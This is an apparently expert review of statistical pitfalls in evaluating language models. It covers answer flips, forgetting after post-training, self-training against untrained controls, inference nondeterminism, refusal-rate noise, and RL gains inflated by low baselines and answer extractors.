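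Cacioli's other check calculated *S* separately for questions of different difficulty. Cacioli reports in one sentence, without figures, that this produced even more reliable change, and infers that the main analysis is conservative. But the total can rise even if many of the changes in questions of medium difficulty are false. The error estimate is smaller for very easy and very hard questions, so a change in a single answer may count as reliable there, and these additions can outnumber the medium-difficulty questions that drop out.

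The sizes of the changes are much better evidence that the versions differ. About 300 Llama questions changed by at least four answers out of ten. Even if all 952 questions had a true solve rate of 0.5, the rate at which chance produces the most large changes, we would expect only about 110 changes of that size. For Qwen, about 470 questions changed that much, compared with at most 75 expected by chance. The versions therefore perform differently on many questions, some better and some worse, although the index is a poor guide to which of the smaller changes are real.

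The results by subject are also hard to attribute to luck in answering. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology, but in physics only about 66 questions improved for every 100 that got worse. Qwen 3 got worse in law, where about 80 questions improved for every 100 that got worse. The physics and law questions were not selected by score, so luck should have moved about as many up as down. Across the 431 questions in both analyses, the changes in the two families correlated at only 0.11, so most changes weren't due to features of the questions that affect all models alike.

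Cacioli had only one training run of each version, however, so the drop in physics could still be due to the random seed rather than Meta's new training recipe.

### What single attempts miss

For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the ten-attempt results with one answer per question at temperature zero. Of the 329 questions that flipped at temperature zero, 83 (25%) had no reliable change by the index. Of the 425 with a reliable change, 179 (42%) didn't flip. Cacioli counts the 83 as false alarms and the 179 as real changes that a single attempt missed.

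These percentages assume the index is correct, but many of its smaller changes may be false. The two methods also measure different things. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while a wrong option stays at 0.5, the model gets three more answers right, on average, in ten sampled attempts, but at temperature zero it is wrong both before and after the change. Whether that counts as a missed change depends on how people will use the model.

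Single answers sampled at an ordinary temperature are noisier. If a question's solve rate *p* is unchanged between two tests, its answer goes from right to wrong with probability p(1 − p), and from wrong to right with the same probability. Cacioli's standard error for Llama 3 implies that p(1 − p) averages 0.034 over the 2,000 questions. So if someone tested Llama 3 twice, with one sampled answer per question, about 3.4% of its answers would go from right to wrong and about 3.4% from wrong to right. For Qwen 3, whose answers vary less, about 1% would change each way.

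Flips also increase the standard error of a paired difference, which is roughly the square root of the number of flips, divided by the number of questions. With 329 flips on 1,997 questions, the standard error is 0.9 points, so a gain of 1.6 points at temperature zero would have a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +3.4.

### Forgetting after post-training

The largest count of flips comes from *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026). Post-training is everything developers do to a model after its first, long training on general text. Harmon and colleagues define forgetting as the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, and *backward transfer* as the share that go from wrong to right. They argue against the common practice of measuring forgetting by the fall in a benchmark's average score, because knowing one American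 president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks, with at least three runs of each at a temperature of 0.6.

This measure will always find at least as much forgetting as the fall in the average score, because

forgetting = fall in score + backward transfer

and backward transfer can't be negative. The authors show that training Qwen 2.5 to write code caused little forgetting by the old measure and a moderate amount by theirs. That some forgetting was hidden is plausible, but the identity guarantees a difference in this direction, and luck in answering widens it. Luck adds flips in both directions, which cancel in the average score but not in a count of losses.

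### The correction for lucky guesses

Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model can get a question right by guessing and then wrong by guessing again. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that the model either knows the answer or picks one of the *k* options at random. Each lucky guess then comes with k − 1 unlucky ones on average. If the score is *a*, unlucky guesses make up 1 − a of all answers and lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1). The correction multiplies the share of lucky guesses before training by the share of wrong answers after it:

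forgetting by chance = (1 − score before)/(k − 1) × (1 − score after)

They subtract this from the observed forgetting and set any negative result to zero. By symmetry, the same amount comes off backward transfer.

Their example is a test with four options on which the score falls from 80% to 70%. They give the observed forgetting as 10% and the corrected figure as about 6%. The formula gives a different result:

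- lucky guesses before training: 0.20/3 = 0.067
- wrong answers after training: 0.30
- forgetting by chance: 0.067 × 0.30 = 0.02
- corrected forgetting: 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08

The answer should be 8%. The product 0.20 × 0.30 is 0.06, so the authors may have left out the division by three and reported the amount to be subtracted. This error is only in the example and isn't evidence about whether their tables are right. The example also assumes that no question went from wrong to right, which is unlikely for a model that guesses.

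The formula itself usually subtracts too little. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions and its knowledge doesn't change between tests. Under the formula's assumptions, it knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the other 26.7%, getting 6.7% right and 20% wrong. When it guesses afresh on the second test, it gets three quarters of that 6.7% wrong, so observed forgetting is 5%. The formula subtracts only 0.067 × 0.20, or 1.3%, which leaves 3.7% counted as forgetting.

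The reason is that the formula multiplies by the error rate over all questions, 20%, while the lucky guesses are all on questions the model doesn't know, where its error rate is 75%. The authors state that they assume independent guesses before and after training, but the formula also needs the questions a model guessed right before training to be no harder than average for it afterwards. The correction also doesn't cover a slip in a long calculation that the model usually gets right, since this isn't a guess between options.

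Harmon and colleagues checked their results with a second measure that is less affected by this bias. It counts only questions on which two runs agreed before training and two runs agreed after it. In the example of the unchanged model, this would reduce false forgetting from 5% to about 1%. The two measures correlated strongly across benchmarks, and they showed nearly the same patterns for models trained from a base model (one that has only learned to continue text). Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the large differences between models, though a strong correlation doesn't show that either measure's values are accurate.

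### Results by type of post-training

The table gives the range of average results for the models in each group, after the correction for guessing. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting below 10% low and between 10% and 20% moderate.

| Type of post-training | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on code or mathematics texts | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
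| Reasoning training from a base model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

The gains were largest in mathematics. After reasoning training from a base model, four of the five models gained about 50 points from free-response mathematics questions that they had previously got wrong and now got right. Losses were often largest in the culture category, which has only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. Among models trained on large amounts of reasoning data, those trained on narrow material such as code forgot more than those trained on a mixture. There was no systematic difference between supervised training on worked solutions and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

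Some of the flips come from how the models were tested. Base models saw a few worked examples before each question, while instruction-tuned models got instructions instead. On MMLU, the base models also answered directly, while the instruction-tuned models wrote out their reasoning first. Part of the improvement in mathematics may therefore come from writing out the reasoning. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the backward transfer to better instruction following.

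Measured forgetting also depends on how answers are marked. Some models trained on code put the right answer inside a program, where the marking software didn't find it, and others replied with a number when the question asked for a letter. When a second language model extracted the answers, the overall trends stayed the same but the worst outlier became less extreme. In earlier tests without worked examples, code models showed heavy forgetting, most of which disappeared when examples were added. The paper acknowledges that its measure can count knowledge as forgotten when a model still has it but no longer shows it in the expected form.

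The study has no untrained control for each model, but INTELLECT-2 comes close to one. The authors think further training left this 32-billion-parameter model largely unchanged, and it had 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. If chance produces roughly that much in a strong model, then the 2.6% forgetting in LIMO, another 32-billion-parameter model, is a small effect. Weaker models answer more questions correctly only some of the time, so chance should flip more of their answers. This could partly explain why forgetting declines with size, for example from 7.7% in the smallest version of s1.1 to 3.9% in the largest. Comparing two runs of each starting model would show how much of the decline is due to chance.

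*CapTrack* (2026), by Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, measured models' robustness and default behaviour as well as whether their answers were correct. It found pronounced changes in robustness and default behaviour after post-training. Instruction tuning caused the largest relative drift. Training on people's preferences between answers caused less, and sometimes restored part of what a model had lost.

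### Why setting negative values to zero creates forgetting

Both the usual measure of forgetting and the corrected one replace negative values with zero, which biases them upward. True forgetting can't be negative, but when it is zero, the estimate will often be negative by chance, and these negative errors are needed to cancel the positive ones.

Suppose a model is unchanged, but noise lowers its score by 3 points in half of the subjects and raises it by 3 in the other half. The average change is zero. If we measure forgetting by counting every rise as zero before averaging, we get 1.5 points of forgetting. Counting every fall as zero would likewise give 1.5 points of improvement, so the model would seem to have both forgotten and learned.

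For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation σ, the average after clipping is

false forgetting = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

With an error of 4 points per subject, this bias is 1.6 points, and adding subjects doesn't reduce it. With 100 subjects, the standard error of the clipped average is only about 0.2 points, so the false forgetting would look highly significant. The bias shrinks as real forgetting grows, because fewer estimates then fall below zero. If the true loss in every subject is 4 points, clipping raises the average only to about 4.3.

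Clipping negative values to zero matters most for the usual measure, where the change in a subject's score is often close to zero. It matters less for the corrected count of flips, but only because the correction for guessing removes too little, leaving most values above zero. If the correction were exact, the estimates for an unchanged model would fall below zero about half the time, and clipping them would bring back some of the false forgetting. Keeping the negative values until after averaging avoids this. A slightly negative average is then a reasonable result for a model that has forgotten nothing.

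## Self-training checked against a model that was not trained

Evaluating the old model a second time would have settled many doubts about forgetting, because any flips between two runs of the same model are noise. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains* for self-training, in which a model learns from its own solutions. They describe seven measurement mistakes, each of which would have changed one of their conclusions.

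Researchers disagree about whether self-training teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. They can't tell from the average score, so they have begun to count the questions a model starts or stops answering correctly after training. Most of the seven mistakes concern those counts.

### The training and the control

Xu and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B. In each of three rounds, they collected solutions to 256 mathematics problems and trained the model on some of them. A method called STaR kept the model's own solutions if they reached the known right answer. Majority voting needed no answer key, because the model solved each problem eight times and the most common answer counted as right. A variant of majority voting used reinforcement learning to reward solutions that agreed with the vote and penalise the rest.

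They also trained copies on correct solutions by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model from OpenAI. This training on a stronger model's solutions, called distillation, served as a positive control, meaning a treatment that ought to work. If the evaluation had detected no improvement even in these copies, detecting none after self-training would have been weak evidence that self-training had failed.

Each model, including an untrained control, attempted every question 128 times at a temperature of 0.8 and once at temperature zero. The three question sets contained 200 questions from MATH-500, all 60 questions from the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests, and 1,163 questions of medium difficulty.

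They needed several sets because a model can lose only questions it already solves. In one run, they applied majority voting to the AIME questions themselves, where the vote was right only 26 to 30% of the time. They had predicted more damage from such poor labels, but the model already solved only eight AIME questions, and it lost none of them.

To find the medium questions, they gave the model eight attempts at each of 10,999 problems and chose from those it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They then measured the baseline with 128 new attempts, whereas Cacioli's study did not use separate attempts for choosing questions and measuring the baseline. The model's average on the chosen questions moved from 52.2% in the first attempts to 55.2% in the new ones through regression to the mean. Because the baseline came from the new attempts, this shift could not be mistaken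 for a gain from training.

### Flips without training

With one answer per question at temperature zero, the untrained control seemed to lose 9 of the 200 MATH-500 questions and gain 6 between two runs. When losses and gains are equally likely, 15 changes will include at least nine losses about 30% of the time. If the developers had trained the model between the runs, they might have reported three losses for every two gains as an effect of training.

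The flips also had little to do with ability. On one number theory question that counted as a loss, the control solved 89.8% of its 128 attempts both times. On an algebra question that counted as a gain, the control's solve rate fell from 13.3% to 2.3%.

Batching was a commonly suspected cause of the flips, because the other requests in a batch can affect rounding. To test this, Xu and colleagues ran the 200 questions twice with 64 requests in progress at once and twice with one request at a time. Flips fell from 16 (8%) to 4 (2%). The model ran on a hosted service, so the remaining flips may come from other customers' requests or from variation deeper in the system.

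Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why repeating a request exactly doesn't prevent this variation. A server normally computes the same result for the same batch, but the batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which numbers are added. The company sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers kept the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary software.

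Other parts of the software can affect a model's answers more than the batch does. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) switched the code that computes attention, the step in which a model weighs the earlier tokens against each other. The text of Qwen3-8B's answers changed on 55% of 256 arithmetic problems, compared with under 1% when the same code ran again. The scores were 90.2% and 92.6%, too close to say that either version was better. Developers who update their software between the two evaluations should run the untrained control on the new version too.

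Since a trivial change in the model can flip even a repeatable answer, Xu and colleagues classified questions by their solve rates over 128 attempts. A question became solved at 0.59 and unsolved below 0.41, and between those values it kept its previous label. The limits come from

0.5 ± 2 × √(1/(4 × 128))

which is two standard errors on either side of one half. (At the first evaluation there is no previous label, so they split the questions at 0.5.) Under this rule, the control lost one MATH-500 question and gained none. On the medium questions, single answers produced 220 flips, and solve rates produced 9.

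For solve rates, a binomial calculation predicts almost the same noise as the control showed, so an analyst could manage without a control. For single answers at temperature zero, the calculation predicts no flips because it includes only sampling randomness.

### Questions the model had never solved

*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) used an *expansion rate* to separate new abilities from greater reliability. This is the share of questions that the trained model solves at least once, out of those the original model failed on every attempt. With 1,024 attempts per question, the rate was 5 to 21% for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and 59% and 66% for two that had learned from a stronger model.

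Xu and colleagues calculated the same rate for their untrained control, using 128 attempts. The control never solved 25 of the 60 AIME questions in its first evaluation, but it solved 7 of those in its second, an expansion rate of 28%.

The control solved each of the seven problems exactly once. One problem asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The control got it right in 1 of its second 128 attempts and a distilled model in 49, but the expansion rate counts both results equally.

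A model can fail a question 128 times in a row even if its solve rate isn't zero. If the true rate is 1 in 128, the model has a 37% chance of failing all 128 attempts. When that happens, it still has a 63% chance of solving the question at least once in the next 128. Making more attempts only moves the problem to harder questions, because the same percentages apply to 1,024 attempts at a question with a solve rate of 1 in 1,024.

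Requiring two successes instead of one reduces the control's seven expansions to zero, but zero out of 25 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. Xu and colleagues had more data than this one comparison, because each training run began with an evaluation of the same untrained model. The 11 such evaluations on AIME make 110 ordered pairs of a "before" and an "after".

| Successes required | Expansion rate in the first comparison | Average over 110 comparisons |
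|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 17.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.3% |

When two successes were required, the majority-vote model that trained on AIME itself had an expansion rate of 4.8%, slightly less than an untrained model achieves on average. Judged by the first comparison alone, this rate would look like a small real gain.

The 110 comparisons reuse 11 evaluations, so they contain much less information than 110 independent ones. Xu and colleagues recalculated the 5.8% estimate from every subset of the evaluations. With four evaluations, as in a study of three training methods and one control, the estimate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%. With nine, it ranged from 4.3% to 6.6%. Calculating it from the pooled solve rates gives only 4.4%, because that method treats a question with no successes so far as impossible to solve.

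These figures don't carry over directly to MATH-Beyond, which uses different questions and more attempts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise users to evaluate the original model again before training, and the result could serve as a control, but their own table doesn't report one. It is therefore hard to say how much of a 5 or 8% expansion is luck, though luck is unlikely to explain 59%.

### Testing each question against pooled baselines

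Xu and colleagues replaced the expansion rate with a separate test for each question. They pooled the 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 baseline attempts per question, and compared the trained model's right answers out of 128 with these pooled results. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that the trained model would get so many right answers if it had the same solve rate as the untrained model.

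For a question with no successes in the baseline, the probabilities are easy to work out. If the trained model solves it once, the chance that this success falls among the last 128 of the 1,536 attempts is 128/1,536, or 0.083. For two successes it is

(128 × 127)/(1,536 × 1,535) = 0.007

and for three it is 0.0006. With only one baseline evaluation of 128 attempts, two successes would give 0.25, which is no evidence at all. Pooling is therefore what makes two successes meaningful.

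Sixty tests at the usual 5% level could produce three false detections by chance. The researchers used *false-discovery control*, which limits the expected share of false results among the detections. It ranks the 60 probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the last rank *k* at which

probability ≤ 0.05 × k/60

All questions up to that rank count as improved. The limit becomes looser when a model improves on many questions, which could favour distillation, but using a fixed limit of 0.01 for every model hardly changed the results.

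To check the test, the researchers removed one evaluation of the untrained model at a time from the pool and treated it as the "after" score. The test detected no change in any of the 11 cases. This is good evidence that the false-alarm rate is low, although 11 cases are too few to rule out a rate as high as 24%.

### What distillation and self-training improved

In the main comparison, each method used the same AIME-style training problems and kept a similar number of examples. The table shows the 22 AIME questions that the untrained model solved at most 5 times in 1,408 attempts separately from the other 38. Where a cell has several numbers, each is the result for a different training seed.

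| Training | Change in average score, points | Improved, of 22 rarely solved | Improved, of 38 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | +1.8 | 2 | 9 |
| Majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
| Reinforcement learning on the vote | +1.6 | 1 | 11 |
| Distillation | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 | 26, 26, 25 |
| None | not applicable | 0 | 0 |

Distillation improved results on 8 to 11 of the rarely solved questions, and self-training on 0 to 2. Distillation's advantage over each form of self-training is statistically significant, even though 36 to 46% of the distilled models' answers were cut off at the length limit.

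The evidence is much weaker for questions that the untrained model never solved, because there were only ten. Across seeds, distillation improved five of them and self-training improved two, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.35). The study therefore shows that distillation helps more with rarely solved questions, but not that self-training can't help with questions the untrained model never solved.

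Xu and colleagues also write that no self-trained model got more than one right answer in 128 attempts on any of the ten problems, and conclude that none had a solve rate above about 2.4%. This conflicts with their table, in which STaR and one majority-vote model each have a detection among the ten. A detection requires at least two right answers, and both of these detections also passed a stricter test that requires three.

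Distillation raised scores more overall, which might explain why it reached more of the rare questions. But a regression that allows for each method's overall improvement still supports a real difference. Distillation raised the odds of solving the 22 questions almost seven times as much as STaR did, while majority voting raised them about as much as STaR. The authors also say that uniform improvement accounts for the self-training results. However, STaR is the reference in this regression, and its odds of solving the 22 questions rose about three times as much as its odds on the others. Some of that difference may be regression to the mean, because the 22 questions were chosen for their low baseline scores.

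The reinforcement-learning result rests on one seed and a badly damaged model. By the end of training, that model hit the length limit on 76% of its answers. With another seed, the average score rose from 18.3% to 29.5% after one round, close to what distillation achieved, but the model collapsed into endless repetition in the next. Meanwhile, the accuracy of its majority votes on the training problems had risen from 77.9% to 85.1%, so the training signal did not indicate a problem.

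These results come from one model, one subject and about 270 training steps, far fewer steps than these self-training methods normally use. The training problems were also much easier than AIME. With STaR, the model found a correct solution to at least 80% of them in every round, and a model that practises mainly what it can already do may be unlikely to learn much harder mathematics. The experiment did not test methods in which the model invents harder problems for itself.

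### Losses larger than the noise

Self-training also made the model worse at many questions it had been able to solve. The results in the table are for the 1,163 medium questions and come from separate training runs.

| | Gained | Lost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 149 | 106 | 55.0% to 60.6% |
| Majority vote | 145 | 88 | 55.0% to 59.0% |
| Distillation | 161 | 177 | 55.0% to 54.6% |
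| Untrained control | 10 | 8 | not applicable |

The control's figures are medians over many possible orderings of its evaluations. Each trained model had four evaluations, so the control needed four as well. With only two evaluations, the control had 4 gains and 5 losses, which would have made the noise look about half as large.

Many of the changes were also too big to be noise. In 20 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, no question's solve rate moved by more than 0.234. Training caused larger drops in 58 of STaR's 106 losses and 60 of majority voting's 88. On one question, the model had to write 199 in binary and subtract the number of zeros from the number of ones. It was right in 104 of 128 attempts before training and in 8 after majority-vote training. In a typical failure, it found the correct binary number, 11000111, but counted six ones instead of five.

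Xu and colleagues chose questions near the boundary between solved and unsolved, where changes are most common, so these counts don't show how much a model forgets in general. The questions also come from a public training set that Qwen3-8B had almost certainly seen, so training may have disturbed memorised answers as well as skills.

An untrained control measures only the noise in evaluation. It can't show whether a second training run would lose the same questions, or whether it would lose more questions than it gained. On 175 of the medium questions, majority voting had 0.55 losses per gain with one seed, but 1.53 and 1.33 with two others. STaR had between 0.45 and 0.74. With the first seed alone, majority voting would have looked like the safer method.

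Counts of gains and losses also need far more questions than averages do, because only questions near the boundary are likely to change. A pilot with 112 questions produced 24 changes per method. Telling the two self-training methods apart would have taken about 249, if they differed as much as they seemed to in the pilot.

Distillation's 177 losses are misleading for another reason. The student had copied its teacher's long-winded style, and the evaluation cut off every answer at 2,048 tokens. The share of answers that hit this limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after the first round, but stayed below 17% for both self-training methods. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so Xu and colleagues exclude these losses. Verma found that raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased one model's score on school arithmetic from 51.6% to 93.2%.

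Among the answers that finished, the distilled model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, and the authors call distillation the most effective method they tested. That increase probably overstates the improvement. Easy questions need shorter answers, so as more answers hit the length limit, those that finish come increasingly from easy questions. Repeating the evaluation with a higher limit would avoid the problem.

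### The apparent loss of refusals

Earlier studies had reported that self-training can make models less safe, for instance by making them refuse fewer harmful requests. Xu and colleagues first tested this with ten prompts, so each prompt accounted for 10 points of the refusal rate. After STaR training, the rate was 10 points lower. One prompt that the model had always refused and now always answered would be enough to produce that drop, even though it seemed to confirm the earlier reports. The rate had also moved up and down from round to round.

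They then wrote 50 prompts in nine categories, including fraud, violence and self-harm, and collected four answers to each. They ran this larger test three times on the same saved models, so any differences between the three results were noise. The table shows the change in refusal rate in percentage points, with 95% intervals where the records had enough data to calculate them.

| | First run | Second run | Third run |
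|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | −5.0 | −1.0 (−8.5 to +6.5) | −0.5 (−6.8 to +5.8) |
| Majority vote | −1.5 | −11.5 (−19.6 to −3.4) | −0.5 (−8.0 to +7.0) |

The 10-point drop after STaR had disappeared, but the second run showed a statistically significant drop of 11.5 points for majority voting. A team that had done only the second run could have published that drop as a safety finding, although the same models showed almost no change in the other two runs.

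The four answers to each prompt tend to agree. This multiplied the variance by an estimated 1.8 to 2.8, so the 200 answers are equivalent to only about 70 to 110 independent ones. Adding prompts would therefore help more than adding answers per prompt.

With 50 prompts, the smallest drop that the test had an 80% chance of detecting was 9 to 12 points. This threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so with the original ten prompts it was 20 to 27 points. Detecting a 10-point drop would take about 40 to 70 prompts, and a 5-point drop about 160 to 290.

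Xu and colleagues conclude that any change in refusals was smaller than about 11 points. But that is the smallest drop the test could reliably detect, not the largest drop the results allow. For majority voting, the three runs average −4.5 points. Because they share the same prompts, the standard error of this average could be nearly as large as that of a single run, about 4 points. The results are therefore compatible with anything from no drop to a drop of 12 points.

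The test also counted an answer as a refusal only if a typical refusal phrase appeared in its first 400 characters. If training had taught the model to change the subject politely instead of refusing, the refusal rate would have fallen without any increase in harmful help.

Batching may flip refusals as well. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reports an experiment that varied which requests shared a batch. Flips between safe and unsafe answers were rare, but 28 of the 31 were from safe to unsafe. According to the paper, 31 flips are too few to justify changing how servers group requests, and a wider comparison of models found no general tendency for batching to harm safety more than ability. Still, if developers tested refusals one at a time before training and in large batches afterwards, they could mistake such flips for an effect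 of the training.

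## Reinforcement-learning gains measured from baselines that are too low

An untrained control shows how much a score varies by chance, but not whether the score understates the model's ability. If a prompt confuses the starting model, the model does equally badly in every run. Training that only teaches it to handle the prompt then looks like an improvement in ability.

Such a baseline can measure the model's score on that test without error. The mistake is to treat it as a measure of something broader, such as how well the model can do mathematics.

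In 2025, two groups that shared one member checked whether low baselines had inflated published gains from reinforcement learning. In the standard form of this training, a program rewards the model when its final answer matches the known correct answer.

### Rerunning the comparisons

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-evaluated released models on six mathematics benchmarks, using the same software for every model. They chose settings such as temperature for each model, and averaged scores over ten runs on the small contest benchmarks and three on the others. The table gives some of their scores before and after reinforcement learning.

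| Starting model | Trained version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Open-RS2 | 28.7 → 31.3 | 22.3 → 22.7 | 84.9 → 84.1 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Oat-Zero | 11.3 → 16.0 | 5.7 → 6.7 | 51.7 → 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 20.7 → 22.7 | 8.7 → 10.7 | 64.3 → 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Oat-Zero | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
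| Qwen2.5 7B | Open Reasoner Zero | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |

R1-Distill had already learned from solutions by DeepSeek's much larger model R1, and training it further with reinforcement learning usually added little. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in any of the three versions. DeepScaleR was the only clear exception. Its gain of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 is about three times the 2.6-point standard error of the difference between two ten-run averages.

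The paper's opening figure makes the gains look weaker because it compares them with the spread of single runs of R1-Distill, which is much wider than the spread of ten-run averages.

Gains from base models held up much better. The four Qwen rows in the table show improvements of 13 to 22 points on MATH500. The paper's summary calls the gains from reinforcement learning modest, which fits the R1-Distill models better than these base models. However, Qwen's instruction-tuned versions often scored as high or higher, and several gains on AIME 2024 nearly vanished on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this drop as overfitting to older benchmarks.

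Their tests also show that a baseline can easily end up too low. Changing only the temperature shifted scores by up to 15%, and changing the hardware shifted them by up to 8%. An instruction-tuned model scored lower when prompts lacked the format used in its training, or when a tight limit was set on answer length.

### One untrained model, five baselines

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compares the baselines in seven widely shared papers with scores for the same models from Qwen's releases or from *A Sober Look*. Most of the papers reported much lower baselines, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the higher baseline. A summary of the essay, Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists unsuitable temperatures as a suspected cause of the low baselines in three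 papers and unsuitable answer formats in two.

One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had nothing to do with whether its answers were right. Random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 49.4 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. But Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the model before this training at 64.3. From that baseline, the gains would be only 6.5 and 14.2 points.

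This subtraction combines a baseline from one evaluation with a final score from another. If the better set-up had also raised the trained model's score, more of the gain would remain. For true rewards, however, 14.2 points is about right. Hochlehnert and colleagues found gains of 12 to 15 points when they evaluated other trained versions of the same model, using the same set-up before and after training. The estimate of 6.5 points for random rewards has no similar check.

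An appendix to *Spurious Rewards* shows how much the baseline depended on the prompt. The table gives the untrained model's scores with five prompts. The last column gives each score divided by the share of answers the marking program could read, assuming the program marked unreadable answers wrong.

| Prompt | Score | Readable answers | Right among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
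| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
| The one from *A Sober Look* | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
| Meaningless placeholder text in Latin | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

Final scores were similar after training with any of the first three prompts. If all three runs ended near 78.5, the score the model reached after training with true rewards and the default prompt, the gains would be 29.1, 22.7 and 15.3 points. The choice of prompt would therefore nearly double the apparent effect of the same training.

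Unreadable answers explain only part of the low baseline. With the second prompt, the model gave fewer readable answers than with the default but scored higher, so the prompt must also have affected how the model solved the problems. Shao and colleagues likewise doubt that format explains much of the difference.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reported that the team's results were robust across several prompts. The ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* still reports gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points. It attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how far each training step can change the model and can strengthen behaviors the model already has. In the 2025 version, runs without clipping showed no meaningful improvement on average.

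The random-reward effect is therefore probably real, but its size depends on the baseline. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Shao and colleagues think the training brings out abilities the model already had, and Chandak and colleagues argue that better prompts and settings could do the same without training.

### The same answer in a different place

An answer extractor is a program that finds the final answer in a model's text so that it can be marked. Many extractors look first for a box, a piece of mathematical typesetting code that models learn to put around their answers. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) marked the same outputs in two ways to measure how much of a gain came from moving answers into the box. Lyu marked them once with extractors copied from public code and once with a new extractor that accepts an answer either in the box or in the text.

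On 500 school science questions from ARC-Challenge, two extractors that read only the box measured a gain of 30.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B from reinforcement learning on mathematics. Lyu's extractor gave a gain of 9.8 points for the same outputs. A third public extractor, which also accepts letters in the text, gave 1.0. This extractor read some of the untrained model's answers that Lyu's had missed, so even 9.8 is too high here. A fourth, which looks for a line beginning "Answer:", gave a loss of 1.8 points.

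Across four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain fell from 22.5 points with the public extractors to 4.0 with Lyu's, so changes in format accounted for 82% of the gain. When language models read a sample of the answers instead, the share was 77%.

These percentages don't apply to mathematics benchmarks such as MATH-500, where both the untrained and the trained models boxed nearly all the answers that Lyu's extractor could read. They also don't apply to every model. For one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain (95% interval −19% to 20%). Lyu wrote the prompts and chose the extractors for each benchmark, so the results are not corrections to any published gain.

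Using the same evaluation for every model doesn't guarantee fair baselines. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model at 3.3% on MATH500, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%. In Lyu's tests, nearly all of this base model's outputs ran until they reached the length limit. If the same thing happened in the earlier evaluation, 3.3% is a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability.

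### How unequal baselines imitate a law of training

Baselines that are measured too low can also make it look as if weak models benefit most from training. Suppose five models all truly improve from 55 to 60, but an unsuitable prompt causes their baselines to be measured at 55, 50, 45, 40 and 35. After training, all five can handle the prompt, so they are correctly measured at 60. The measured gains are then 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 points, which have a perfect negative correlation with the measured baselines.

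The pattern arises because the shortfall differs between models. If every baseline were 10 points too low, every gain would be 10 points too high, and there would be no correlation.

More attempts at each question would only measure the wrong baselines more precisely. The corrections used for blood pressure would also fail, because repeated runs would agree closely and make the reliability seem almost 1. A second baseline helps only if it comes from a different prompt, extractor or settings.

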